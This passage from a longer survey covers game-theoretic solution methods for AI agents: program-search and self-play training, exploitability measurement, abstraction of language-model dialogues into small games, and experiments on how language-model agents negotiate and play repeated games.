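| First attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Repeated revision | 99.3 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

The programs did far better than the neural networks in both games. More thorough searches also led to smaller worst losses, but the rock-paper-scissors results varied so much between runs that the difference between 25.2 and 31.6 may be chance. When the model could revise its programs and was given the opponents' code instead of descriptions, its average in rock-paper-scissors rose to 159.8, with a worst loss of 37.7. When it had no information about its opponents, its worst loss was 614.2.

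A language model that chose every move itself scored higher in rock-paper-scissors, averaging 193.2 with a worst loss of 67.2. But it needed 1,000 model calls per match, whereas a finished program needs none.

People can also read the programs. The best one for rock-paper-scissors combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next move and gives much more weight to those that have worked recently. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to work out whether a raise is worthwhile, so it stops bluffing against an opponent that always calls.

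The worst losses in the table may understate the agent's exploitability in the full game. They cover only 43 opponents in one game and three in the other, and a program written specifically to beat the agent might win more. A player entering the last of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors could have seen any of about 10^476 sequences of opponent moves, so the opponents in the table test a tiny part of what the agent could do.

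*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loop to design algorithms. One player's programs solve problems such as packing items into bins or planning delivery routes, and the other player's programs generate problems that are hard for those solvers. The resulting solvers did better on new kinds of problems than solvers trained by the same search method on a fixed set of problems. The paper measures exploitability using the best programs its search can find, which may fall short of true best responses, so the measure can be too low.

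Writing policies as code reduces the number of games needed for training, but a prompt still has to describe the game and the opponents to the model. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether this approach will work for games such as Stratego and StarCraft, where descriptions of the current position and the opponents' strategies may be too long for a prompt.

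## What can be done when the game tree itself is too large?

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible histories of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words of English. An agent that remembers everything it has read and written has a separate information set for each history it may have to continue. The sequence form needs at least one weight per information set, so it is as unusable as the table of plans for agents that exchange free text. Algorithms that visit the whole tree or store a number for every information set, including the basic form of counterfactual regret minimization, are unusable for the same reason.

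### How many policies a network can express

A complete plan for such an agent specifies one token for every history. Even if we count only histories of exactly 1,000 tokens, there are 10^(5 × 10^5,000) plans, a number with about 5 × 10^5,000 digits.

A network can express far fewer plans. One with 10 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 160 billion bits, or 20 gigabytes, so it has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^11) possible settings, a number with about 48 billion digits. That is too many settings to list, but they cover only a tiny share of the plans. The network can express only plans regular enough to fit into 20 gigabytes, and these may not include an equilibrium strategy.

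The number of settings is finite, so we can imagine a payoff table with one row for each. By Nash's theorem, this table has an equilibrium if developers may pick a network at random before play. No other setting of the same network would earn more against that equilibrium, but a larger network or a different kind of program might.

### Games described by a short program

The rules of a game can fit on a page even when its tree is too large for any computer to store. Computer scientists call a game succinct if its description is much smaller than its payoff table. In a circuit game, for example, a small logical circuit computes a player's payoff from everyone's moves.

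Suppose two players each set 50 switches without seeing the other's, and a logical formula over all 100 switches decides who wins. The formula may be short, but the table has 2^100 cells, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Writing out the table and solving a linear program would give the game's value, but this takes exponential time. *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete* (Ianovski, 2014) shows that no algorithm is fast on all such games. Deciding whether the value reaches a given number is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, and some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

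With many players, even modest goals become hard. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies circuit games in which players do not randomise. Deciding whether some combination of moves lets every player avoid its worst response to the others' moves is NP-complete, as is deciding whether there is a Nash equilibrium without randomising.

The problem becomes easier if some players may do badly. Suppose each player has ten moves. If everyone moves at random, each player makes its best move with probability at least 1/10 and avoids its worst with probability at least 9/10. We can therefore quickly find a combination in which a tenth of the players make their best move, or one in which nine tenths avoid their worst. Ahunbay and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard in both cases.

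These are worst-case results. They rule out a fast procedure that takes the rules of any game and returns an equilibrium, but they don't show that a particular game is hard. The proofs build games whose payoffs encode arbitrary logical problems, and most games that people play or study were not designed that way. For example, the number-picking game that slows down double oracle has a very short description and an enormous table, but its equilibrium is to pick the highest number.

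A short description doesn't always make the general problem harder. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) points out that the extensive form is itself a compact description of a payoff table, yet we can compute the value of a zero-sum tree in polynomial time.

Dark hex on a 3-by-3 board is another game with an easy solution. Two players place pieces that the opponent cannot see, and each tries to connect its own pair of opposite sides. The game has 19 billion states, but *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) gives a deterministic strategy with which the first player always wins, and the strategy fits in a single diagram. Researchers have to check each large game individually to find out whether it has a solution like this.

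### Training a policy against itself

In self-play reinforcement learning, a network plays both sides of a game many times. After each batch of games, a policy-gradient method adjusts the network's parameters to make moves that turned out better than expected more likely. Each update therefore turns one behaviour strategy directly into another, without the program ever listing plans or information sets. What the network learns in one situation also changes its behaviour in similar situations it has never encountered.

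This gives up the guarantees of linear programming, because expected payoffs are not linear in the move probabilities. Simple self-play can also cycle without settling at an equilibrium. In the game where two agents each choose channel A or B, the first wants to match and the second wants to differ. Suppose the first agent picks A 60 percent of the time and the second picks A half the time. The second agent earns more with B, so it shifts towards B. The first agent follows, and once it picks B more often than A, the second shifts back towards A. Their choices keep cycling around the equilibrium, where both pick A half the time.

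The average of past strategies can still approach equilibrium, but developers would prefer the latest network to converge so that they don't have to store all the old networks or train another one to imitate their average.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, propose magnetic mirror descent (MMD) for this purpose. At each step, the new policy is the π that maximises

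expected value of q under π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy)

Here q gives the value of each move against the current opponent. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are the same. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet, which is often uniformly random. This pull is the regularisation, and α sets its strength. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, and a larger η allows larger steps. For a single decision, the solution is

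new probability of a move ∝ [current probability × ρ^(αη) × e^(ηq)]^(1/(1 + αη))

where ρ is the magnet's probability for that move. If α is zero, this is the multiplicative weights update.

In the channel game, let α and η both be 0.2 and let the magnet be uniform. After one update, the second agent picks A 48.1 percent of the time. The first agent's probability of picking A falls from 60 to 59.6 percent, even though A and B currently earn it the same payoff, because the magnet pulls it towards one half. Near the equilibrium, each update shrinks the pair's distance from it by about 2 percent, so a distance of 0.1 falls to about 0.014 after 100 updates. With α = 0, each update would increase the distance by about 2 percent.

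Sokota and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, MMD converges exponentially fast to a regularised equilibrium if η is small enough relative to α. The proof covers payoff tables and the sequence form, but not neural networks that learn from sampled games. The regularised equilibrium usually differs from a Nash equilibrium. For example, a player with a uniform magnet and two moves worth 1 and 0 picks the worse move 12 percent of the time if α is 0.5, and 0.7 percent if α is 0.2. Developers therefore usually lower α during training.

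Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, instead periodically replaces the magnet with the current policy. In theory, the resulting series of regularised equilibria converges to a Nash equilibrium.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training single agents, has features similar to those of MMD. Its entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying random, much like a uniform magnet. PPO also limits how far each update can change the policy. With a limit of 20 percent, for instance, an update gains nothing by raising the probability of a good move from 0.5 to more than 0.6. If MMD works because of these features, a well-tuned PPO should also do well in games with hidden information.

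### A test with exact exploitability

Until recently, researchers could not easily check this. They mostly measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets, or played their programs against each other in larger ones. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five much larger two-player zero-sum games.

| Game | States | Information sets | Value to the first player |
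|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark hex, 3 by 3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 by 3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, players cannot see their opponent's pieces. In the abrupt versions, a player that tries to use an occupied cell loses its turn instead of choosing again.

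The software converts the trained policies into realization plans x and y, computes Ay and xᵀA, where A is the payoff matrix, and works backwards from these products to each player's best response. It generates the entries of A as it needs them instead of storing the whole matrix. The sequence form is about 1,000 times smaller than these game trees because each information set covers many states. One calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds. OpenSpiel's general-purpose best-response code ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory.

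Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy-gradient methods: PPO, its variant phasic policy gradient (PPG), and MMD. The others were R-NaD, PSRO, NFSP (which trains best responses to the average of past policies) and ESCHER (a neural-network version of counterfactual regret minimization). For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five combinations with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the experiment took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

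PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall, with roughly similar results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but were usually worse. ESCHER did badly in every game. PSRO found an equilibrium of dark hex in some runs but did poorly in most of the other games. In abrupt dark hex, at least half of PSRO's combinations of settings produced policies with an exploitability of 1, the maximum, at which a best response wins every game. Training each best response for longer did not help. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

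Earlier studies may have found policy-gradient methods weak because of the settings they used. These methods worked best with an entropy bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who used PPO with its defaults would have trained it with far too little regularisation.

This is good evidence that simple methods are worth trying first, but Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of the five games are similar, and the experiment included only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of successors. The other algorithms might also do better with longer training or settings outside the range tested. The researchers expected policy-gradient methods to win and ask readers to scrutinise how they tuned the competitors. One of the researchers, Samuel Sokota, also helped develop MMD.

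In games of this size, algorithms that store a number for every move at every information set are still far more accurate than neural networks. Discounted CFR, which gives less weight to old regrets, reached an exploitability of 0.0004 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.001 in abrupt dark hex after 512 iterations. MMD with a neural network reached about 0.14 and 0.20. Networks become necessary when the information sets no longer fit in memory.

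### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego's game tree is far too large to enumerate. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program trained by regularised self-play. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

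Training Ataraxos took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, plus four days on four of them for a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The total cost was less than $8,000. DeepNash, which did not reach the level of the best human players, cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million to train. It used about 5.5 billion games of self-play, compared with 163 million for Ataraxos.

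The developers started with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduced both. If they reduced the regularisation too slowly, the program remained weak. If they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play then became too predictable, so it stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

Regularisation also matters during play. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its options using its own network for both sides, and makes one MMD update to its policy for that move. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, on a scale where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of games. Without the term that keeps the updated policy close to the network's, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search found moves that worked only against the network's own way of playing.

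Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler method. In this online strategy game, two players move armies across a grid at the same time, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture the opponent's base. The researchers trained a network with PPO and an entropy bonus for seven days on four graphics processors. It always played against its current self, without examples of human play, and was rewarded only for winning or losing.

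The agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public server. The version that played used the average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. From early in training, this averaged network was stronger than the latest one, by a mean of 65 Elo points. The theory of averaging strategies doesn't explain this result, because averaging the parameters of two networks is not the same as averaging their realization plans. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network may preserve good responses to styles of play that no longer come up in training.

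### Estimating exploitability with a trained opponent

A match result says how a policy does against one opponent, whereas exploitability depends on the best possible opponent. In Stratego, an exact best response is out of reach. Researchers can instead freeze the policies π₁ and π₂ and train new opponents c₁ and c₂ against them. No opponent can earn more than a best response, so

[u₁(c₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, c₂)] / 2 ≤ exploitability(π)

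In the channel game, the exploitability was 0.1 because an opponent that always picks B wins 0.2 per round from the first agent. If training stops when the new opponent picks B only 80 percent of the time, it wins 0.12 per round, and the estimated exploitability is 0.06. If the opponent still picks at random after training, the estimate is zero.

Apart from sampling error, a high estimate therefore proves that a policy is exploitable, but a low one may only mean that the search for an opponent was too weak. Estimates are comparable only if researchers put the same effort into finding each opponent.

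*NashDreamer* uses such estimates for games that are too large for an exact calculation. It learns a model of the game and trains its policy partly in games simulated by that model, using R-NaD or MMD. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, the simulated games let R-NaD reach its usual final exploitability with about a quarter of the real moves it otherwise needs.

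For two larger games, the evaluation used ten PPO opponents trained against each side of the frozen policy, with 100,000 games played against each opponent. The estimate is the sum of the best result against each side, which gives a lower bound on NashConv. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Training method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD alone | 0.73 | 1.02 |
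| MMD with the learned model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD alone | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| R-NaD with the learned model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

R-NaD was better in Goofspiel, a game of secret bids for prizes, and MMD was better in Battleship. The learned model helped only the better method in each game, and results varied widely between runs. In Goofspiel, the model roughly halved R-NaD's estimate, but this improvement did not show in win rates in direct matches.

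Human opponents can also look for weaknesses. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it between games, and received an extra $100 for each win. This makes his single win more informative than a series of casual games would be. But he played only 20 games, and a program can search for weaknesses over far more.

### Strong Go programs that lose to trained adversaries

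In Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to bluff or randomise. KataGo, a freely available program, plays the game far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested it against an adversary trained specifically to beat it. The adversary used a cyclic attack, built around a ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played almost without searching ahead, and 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo's search was allowed 4,096 visits to positions before each move.

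If we count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary gained an average of 0.946 per game in the second test. Assuming the adversary played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.946 out of a possible 1, even though KataGo was one of the strongest Go players in the world.

KataGo's developers then trained new networks to resist the attack. Against a network released in May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played almost without search, and none of 400 when it searched more. The weakness had almost disappeared against that adversary, but after the researchers trained it further, it beat the new networks with another version of the same attack. The researchers had fixed an earlier weakness, which involved passing, by hand, but they left open how to make a Go program immune to the cyclic attack without weakening its play.

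## Can conversations between language-model agents be modelled as small games?

Two agents haggling over a price may make only a few choices that matter, such as whether to sound firm, what price to name and when to give way. Since no one can write out a tree of every possible message, researchers can replace free text with a short list of such choices, solve the small game and have the agents follow the solution. Game theorists call the small game an abstraction of the large one. It is useful only if its equilibrium strategies still work well when the agents, or their opponents, can write anything they like.

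### Tones and arguments as moves

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) turned dialogues into game trees using Google's PaLM 2 models. On its turn, a player picks an instruction from a fixed list, such as "use an assertive tone". A language model then writes the message, based on the instruction and the conversation so far. The same instruction can produce different messages, so the message is a chance move. The other player sees the message but not the instruction. Each player remembers its own instructions, which preserves perfect recall. The conversation ends after a fixed number of messages or when a model judges that it is over. A model then reads the conversation and assigns the payoffs.

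Even a small tree of this kind takes a lot of computation. Suppose two agents send two messages each, choosing one of four tones for each message, and the program samples two messages per tone. Each turn then has eight branches, so the tree has 8^4 = 4,096 endings. Building it requires generating 4,680 messages and judging all 4,096 endings.

Gemp and colleagues tested three kinds of conversation. Players choose which day to propose when scheduling meetings, which tone to use when trading fruit, and whether to appeal to logic, character or emotion when debating. The researchers generated 200 games of each kind and solved them with counterfactual regret minimization. They compared the solver's strategy with a baseline in which the model received the uninformative instruction "any".

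| Conversation | Gain from switching to the solver's strategy | Remaining incentive to deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meeting scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The first column shows what a player gains by adopting the solver's strategy when both had been using the baseline. The second shows NashConv when both players follow the solver. The gain is about four times the remaining incentive to deviate in each case, but both columns cover only the listed instructions. They do not measure what an agent could gain by inventing a rival offer or trying an unlisted tone.

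The results also depend on how well the language models write in the intended style and assign payoffs. In debate, a separate model identified the intended style of argument from the message in 75 of 100 cases. The larger PaLM 2 model's errors in assigning payoffs were often below 10 percent of the possible range.

Gemp and colleagues also expanded the list of instructions, using policy-space response oracles. In fruit trading, they started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and "submissive" was the most likely choice in equilibrium. The program then tried random new instructions against this equilibrium and kept the one that earned the most. It added "angry" first, then "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". This search can continue as long as the budget allows, but it can never cover everything an agent might write.

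A new conversation will usually contain messages that are not in the solved tree. Gemp and colleagues therefore trained a small network to imitate the solver's choices and tested it on new games. They then considered a game in which players choose either an agent guided by this network or the baseline agent to negotiate for them. In equilibrium, players chose the guided agent about 76 percent of the time for fruit trading but only 44 percent for meeting scheduling.

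### Strategies as mixtures of human groups

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, argue that equilibria over a short list of tones may help little in predicting behaviour outside that list. They use a continuous range of strategies instead. Their agents run social media accounts, and each chooses how much weight to give the views of several human groups. If one group agrees with a statement 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, an agent with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 agrees 65 percent of the time. The weights therefore determine how the agent responds to any prompt.

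The payoff of an account with weights w is

β_A × aᵀw − β_I × wᵀCw − β_D × (sum of wᵀv over the weights v of the other accounts)

The first term rewards the account for appealing to large groups, and the vector a lists each group's share of the population. The second penalises inconsistency. If two groups' answers differ by c, that pair adds c × (the sum of their two weights)² to wᵀCw. The third penalises resemblance to other accounts. A platform can influence the three β values through its ranking and promotion rules.

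Suppose an account gives some weight to every group. Its weights are a best response exactly when every group has the same marginal payoff, so that shifting a little weight from one group to another gains nothing. This gives one linear equation per group. With M accounts, the solution is

w = [2β_I C + (M − 1)β_D I]⁻¹ (β_A a − λ1)

where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, and λ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. All accounts use the same weights. If any weight comes out at zero or below, the game has no interior equilibrium, meaning one in which every account gives weight to every group.

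For example, suppose there are two accounts and three groups with population shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and β_A and β_D are both 1. The first two groups always answer alike, and the third differs from each of them by 0.1. Without an inconsistency penalty, the third group would get a weight of 0.4. Its weight falls to 0.31 at β_I = 1, 0.17 at β_I = 3, 0.05 at β_I = 5 and zero at β_I = 6, even though it is the largest group.

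Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated equilibria using models trained on data about political leanings, world regions and personality traits. They count a group as excluded if its weight is below 5 percent. Exclusion occurred over large, connected ranges of β values, and groups of moderate size with moderate views were the most likely to keep their weight. In one set of results, neuroticism, the most common personality trait, almost disappeared when the inconsistency penalty was high. A larger β_D reduced exclusion.

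Exclusion was also more common with reasoning models. Where an interior equilibrium existed, the rate was 5.0 percent for a reasoning model with four billion parameters and 1.1 percent for a similar model without reasoning. But the models only supplied the groups' answers and did not run accounts or choose weights, so these rates are predictions about agents rather than observations of them.

The solution is simple because each account's payoff is concave in its own weights. If no small change to the weights raises a concave payoff, no large change does either, so the equal-payoff condition is enough to identify a best response.

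The form of the inconsistency penalty makes the payoff concave, but it can also penalise an account that never contradicts itself. In the example, wᵀCw is 0.2 for an account that puts all its weight on the third group, and only 0.05 for one that divides its weight equally between the first two. A penalty that counted only disagreements within an account's own mixture would be zero for both, but the payoff would no longer be concave. Some of the predicted exclusion may therefore come from the formula and not from competition between accounts.

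Wang and colleagues concentrate on interior equilibria because they consider exclusion inevitable in all others. But every group can also have a voice when accounts specialise. Suppose there are two accounts and two groups with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and β_A and β_D are both 1. In the interior equilibrium, both accounts use weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reward for reach exactly cancels the penalty for similarity. In another equilibrium, one account speaks only for the larger group and the other only for the smaller one. They earn 0.7 and 0.3, which is more than either earns in the interior equilibrium. The inconsistency penalty doesn't affect this comparison, because with two groups it is the same for all weights.

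### What a short list leaves out

Rock-paper-scissors shows how misleading a restricted game can be. If scissors is left out, as in the double oracle example, both players choose paper and NashConv is 0. In the full game, scissors always beats paper, so the same pair of strategies has a NashConv of 2, the highest possible value.

The damage is smaller if we restrict only one player. Suppose player 1 can't use scissors but player 2 can. Player 1's best strategy is then to play rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, which loses at most 1/3 per round on average. Because this strategy accounts for all three of player 2's moves, player 1 avoids the worst outcome even though it can't play scissors.

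*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) cites a general theorem about abstractions of two-player zero-sum games, in which a player treats different information sets as the same. If only one player's information is simplified this way, a finer abstraction never makes that player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable in the original game. The theorem fails if the opponent's information is simplified too.

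In that case, *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2014) points out that a more detailed abstraction can produce a worse strategy. Adding options can have the same effect. Suppose each player in rock-paper-scissors has only one possible instruction, "pick a move at random". Neither player can be exploited. If we add "rock" and "paper" to both players' lists, "paper" beats "rock" and does as well as random play against the other listed options. A solver may therefore choose "paper", which always loses to scissors, a move on neither list.

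We can limit the error if the list contains a good substitute for every plan we leave out. Suppose that for each omitted plan, some listed plan earns at most δ less against every listed plan the opponent might use. A player at an equilibrium of the small game can then gain at most δ by leaving the list, because switching to the substitute gains nothing and the omitted plan earns at most δ more than the substitute. If we omit scissors from rock-paper-scissors, the best substitute is paper and δ is 1, so the bound is weak. In a conversation, we would need to know δ for every message the opponent might send.

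Kroer and Sandholm prove more detailed bounds for abstractions that merge information sets of a known game. The bounds depend on how much the merged situations differ in their payoffs and in the probabilities of chance moves. Payoff differences are weighted by the probability of reaching each ending, and the total grows with the number of decisions a player makes in one play, not with the number of information sets in the whole game. In a small dice-based poker game, the bounds ranged from roughly the size of the actual regret to 100 times larger. But these results require a way to match the endings of merged situations, which nobody has for free text.

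### The warning from poker

Poker programs relied on abstraction for years. No-limit Texas hold'em for two players can have more than 10^160 decision points, so developers grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. They solved this smaller game and translated every real bet into a similar one that it allowed.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a simple opponent called local best response. Local best response uses the program's strategy to track how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible hands. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often its own hand would win if neither player bet again. It then picks the most profitable option. Its average winnings give a lower bound on how much the program can lose.

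The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition were separated by less than 0.02 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The programs that Lisý and Bowling tested lost several big blinds per hand against local best response, whereas folding every hand would have lost only 0.75.

Lisý and Bowling attribute more of the loss to grouping hands than to restricting bets, but restricting bets can also make a program exploitable. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes a program that did not group hands but modelled only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and bet everything. When local best response considered other bet sizes, it could exploit this program too. An opponent in a negotiation could do the same by writing messages that do not fit any of the modelled tones.

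Researchers can measure this error directly if the original game is small enough. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) groups private hands, solves the smaller game and then computes an exact best response in the full one. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) runs a similar test on abstractions learned by a neural network. With enough capacity, the learned version of the card game Goofspiel closely matched the original, but in another game, Oshi-Zumo, a poor abstraction led to worse strategies. No comparable test exists for open conversation, where nobody can compute a best response over all possible messages.

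### Do negotiating agents follow the predicted equilibrium?

Even a good small game won't predict behaviour if the agents don't play its equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about money should accept any positive offer. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies found that language models, like people, refuse low offers unless instructed to act as purely rational maximisers.

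*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with people. The models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than the human players. These tendencies can conflict, since a player that gives away half its money when it could keep everything is fair but does not maximise its payoff. We therefore cannot predict which way an agent will depart from equilibrium just from knowing that it is a language model.

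In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) made a much more detailed comparison, using 9,840 negotiations between models. A buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and can attach messages. Each agent's prompt gives both sides' discount factors, which reduce the value of a deal with each further round. A profit in the third round is worth 81 percent of the same profit in the first if the factor is 0.9, and 16 percent if it is 0.4.

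Liang and Xu calculated a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players choose optimally at every point and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They compared it with how nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself.

| | Average rounds | Share of possible gains | Share after the cost of delay | Deals that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
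| **Strongest models** | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| **Middle models** | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| **Weakest models** | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The equilibrium predicts fairly well whether the agents reach an efficient deal, especially for the strongest models, but not how long they take. The delay would matter a lot if the discount factors reflected a real loss from waiting, but a round between two programs may take only seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

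The division of the gains also depended on things the equilibrium leaves out. Buyers received on average 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models, although all played the same game. With GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent when agents could exchange only numerical offers, without free-text messages. The messages did not affect any payoff directly, but a model of the offers alone would have missed their effect.

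The small game did include the most important influence on the shares, the discount factors in the prompts, which accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced. Bargaining theory also treats patience as central. But companies can put any discount factor in the prompt, even if it doesn't reflect how much they actually lose from delay. This suggests a different small game, in which the players are companies and their moves are choices of model and prompt.

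*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a related framework in which agents choose reasoning prompts as strategies. An equilibrium over prompts can differ from a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, because a prompt influences an agent's moves without fully controlling them.

### From beliefs to moves

An agent can miss a best response because it misjudges its opponent, or because it judges the opponent correctly and still picks the wrong move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) separated these causes in three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). In one set of tests, a model repeatedly played a game with two moves against an opponent that chose its moves with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a linear predictor, called a probe, to estimate those probabilities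 from the model's internal activity.

A best response to the probe's estimates would have earned a higher payoff than Llama's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's play achieved only 34.4 percent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. The model contained the information needed for better play but did not use it reliably. The same was true when the researchers used the model's stated beliefs instead.

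The models also favoured the move labelled "A". When the researchers changed the labels, the models favoured whichever move was now labelled "A". Relabelling the moves in a payoff table does not change the equilibria, so an equilibrium analysis cannot capture this kind of bias.

The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first. The gap was smaller for newer commercial models, including reasoning models. It largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two moves but returned in games with three.

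### Approaching equilibrium through repeated play

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) gives conditions under which agents that play each other many times eventually learn to play nearly as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Each agent keeps a list of strategies its opponent might be using and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. It then draws one strategy according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it.

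Best-responding to a single draw loses little expected payoff once the agent is nearly certain. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent gives tit for tat a probability of 0.9 and constant defection 0.1, this bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the bound is about 0.02.

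The result covers only situations that arise in play, so an agent may remain wrong about how its opponent would have reacted to moves the agent never made. The proof also requires the opponent's true strategy to be on the list from the start, and that strategy, or one equivalent for the agent's decisions, must become distinguishable from the others over time. The proof excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, where each player would do worse by openly committing to one move than by randomising.

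Kang tested three methods on five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about sales promotions. Copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other for at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per game. In the first method, the model gave a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then responded. In the third, it identified the opponent's strategy from a list, and a program simulated possible replies and chose the best. The table shows how often play matched an equilibrium around the end of the 200 rounds, as a range over the five games.

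| Method | Any listed equilibrium | A specified cooperative equilibrium | The same, with payoffs unknown at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then respond | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Identify a strategy, then plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column is an easy test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as successes. The second is much harder because the agents must follow a particular pattern that only the threat of later punishment sustains. Only the third method passed it, with considerable help. Its prompts described the cooperative strategy and told the agents to expect it from their opponents, and its planning program evaluated a fixed list of replies. The experiment therefore shows that agents can follow the equilibrium of a small game when their designers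 build that game into the prompts and the planning program.

Agents without this support may not meet the proof's conditions. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models' internal estimates at first changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but less closely as a game went on. In the repeated two-move games, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10.
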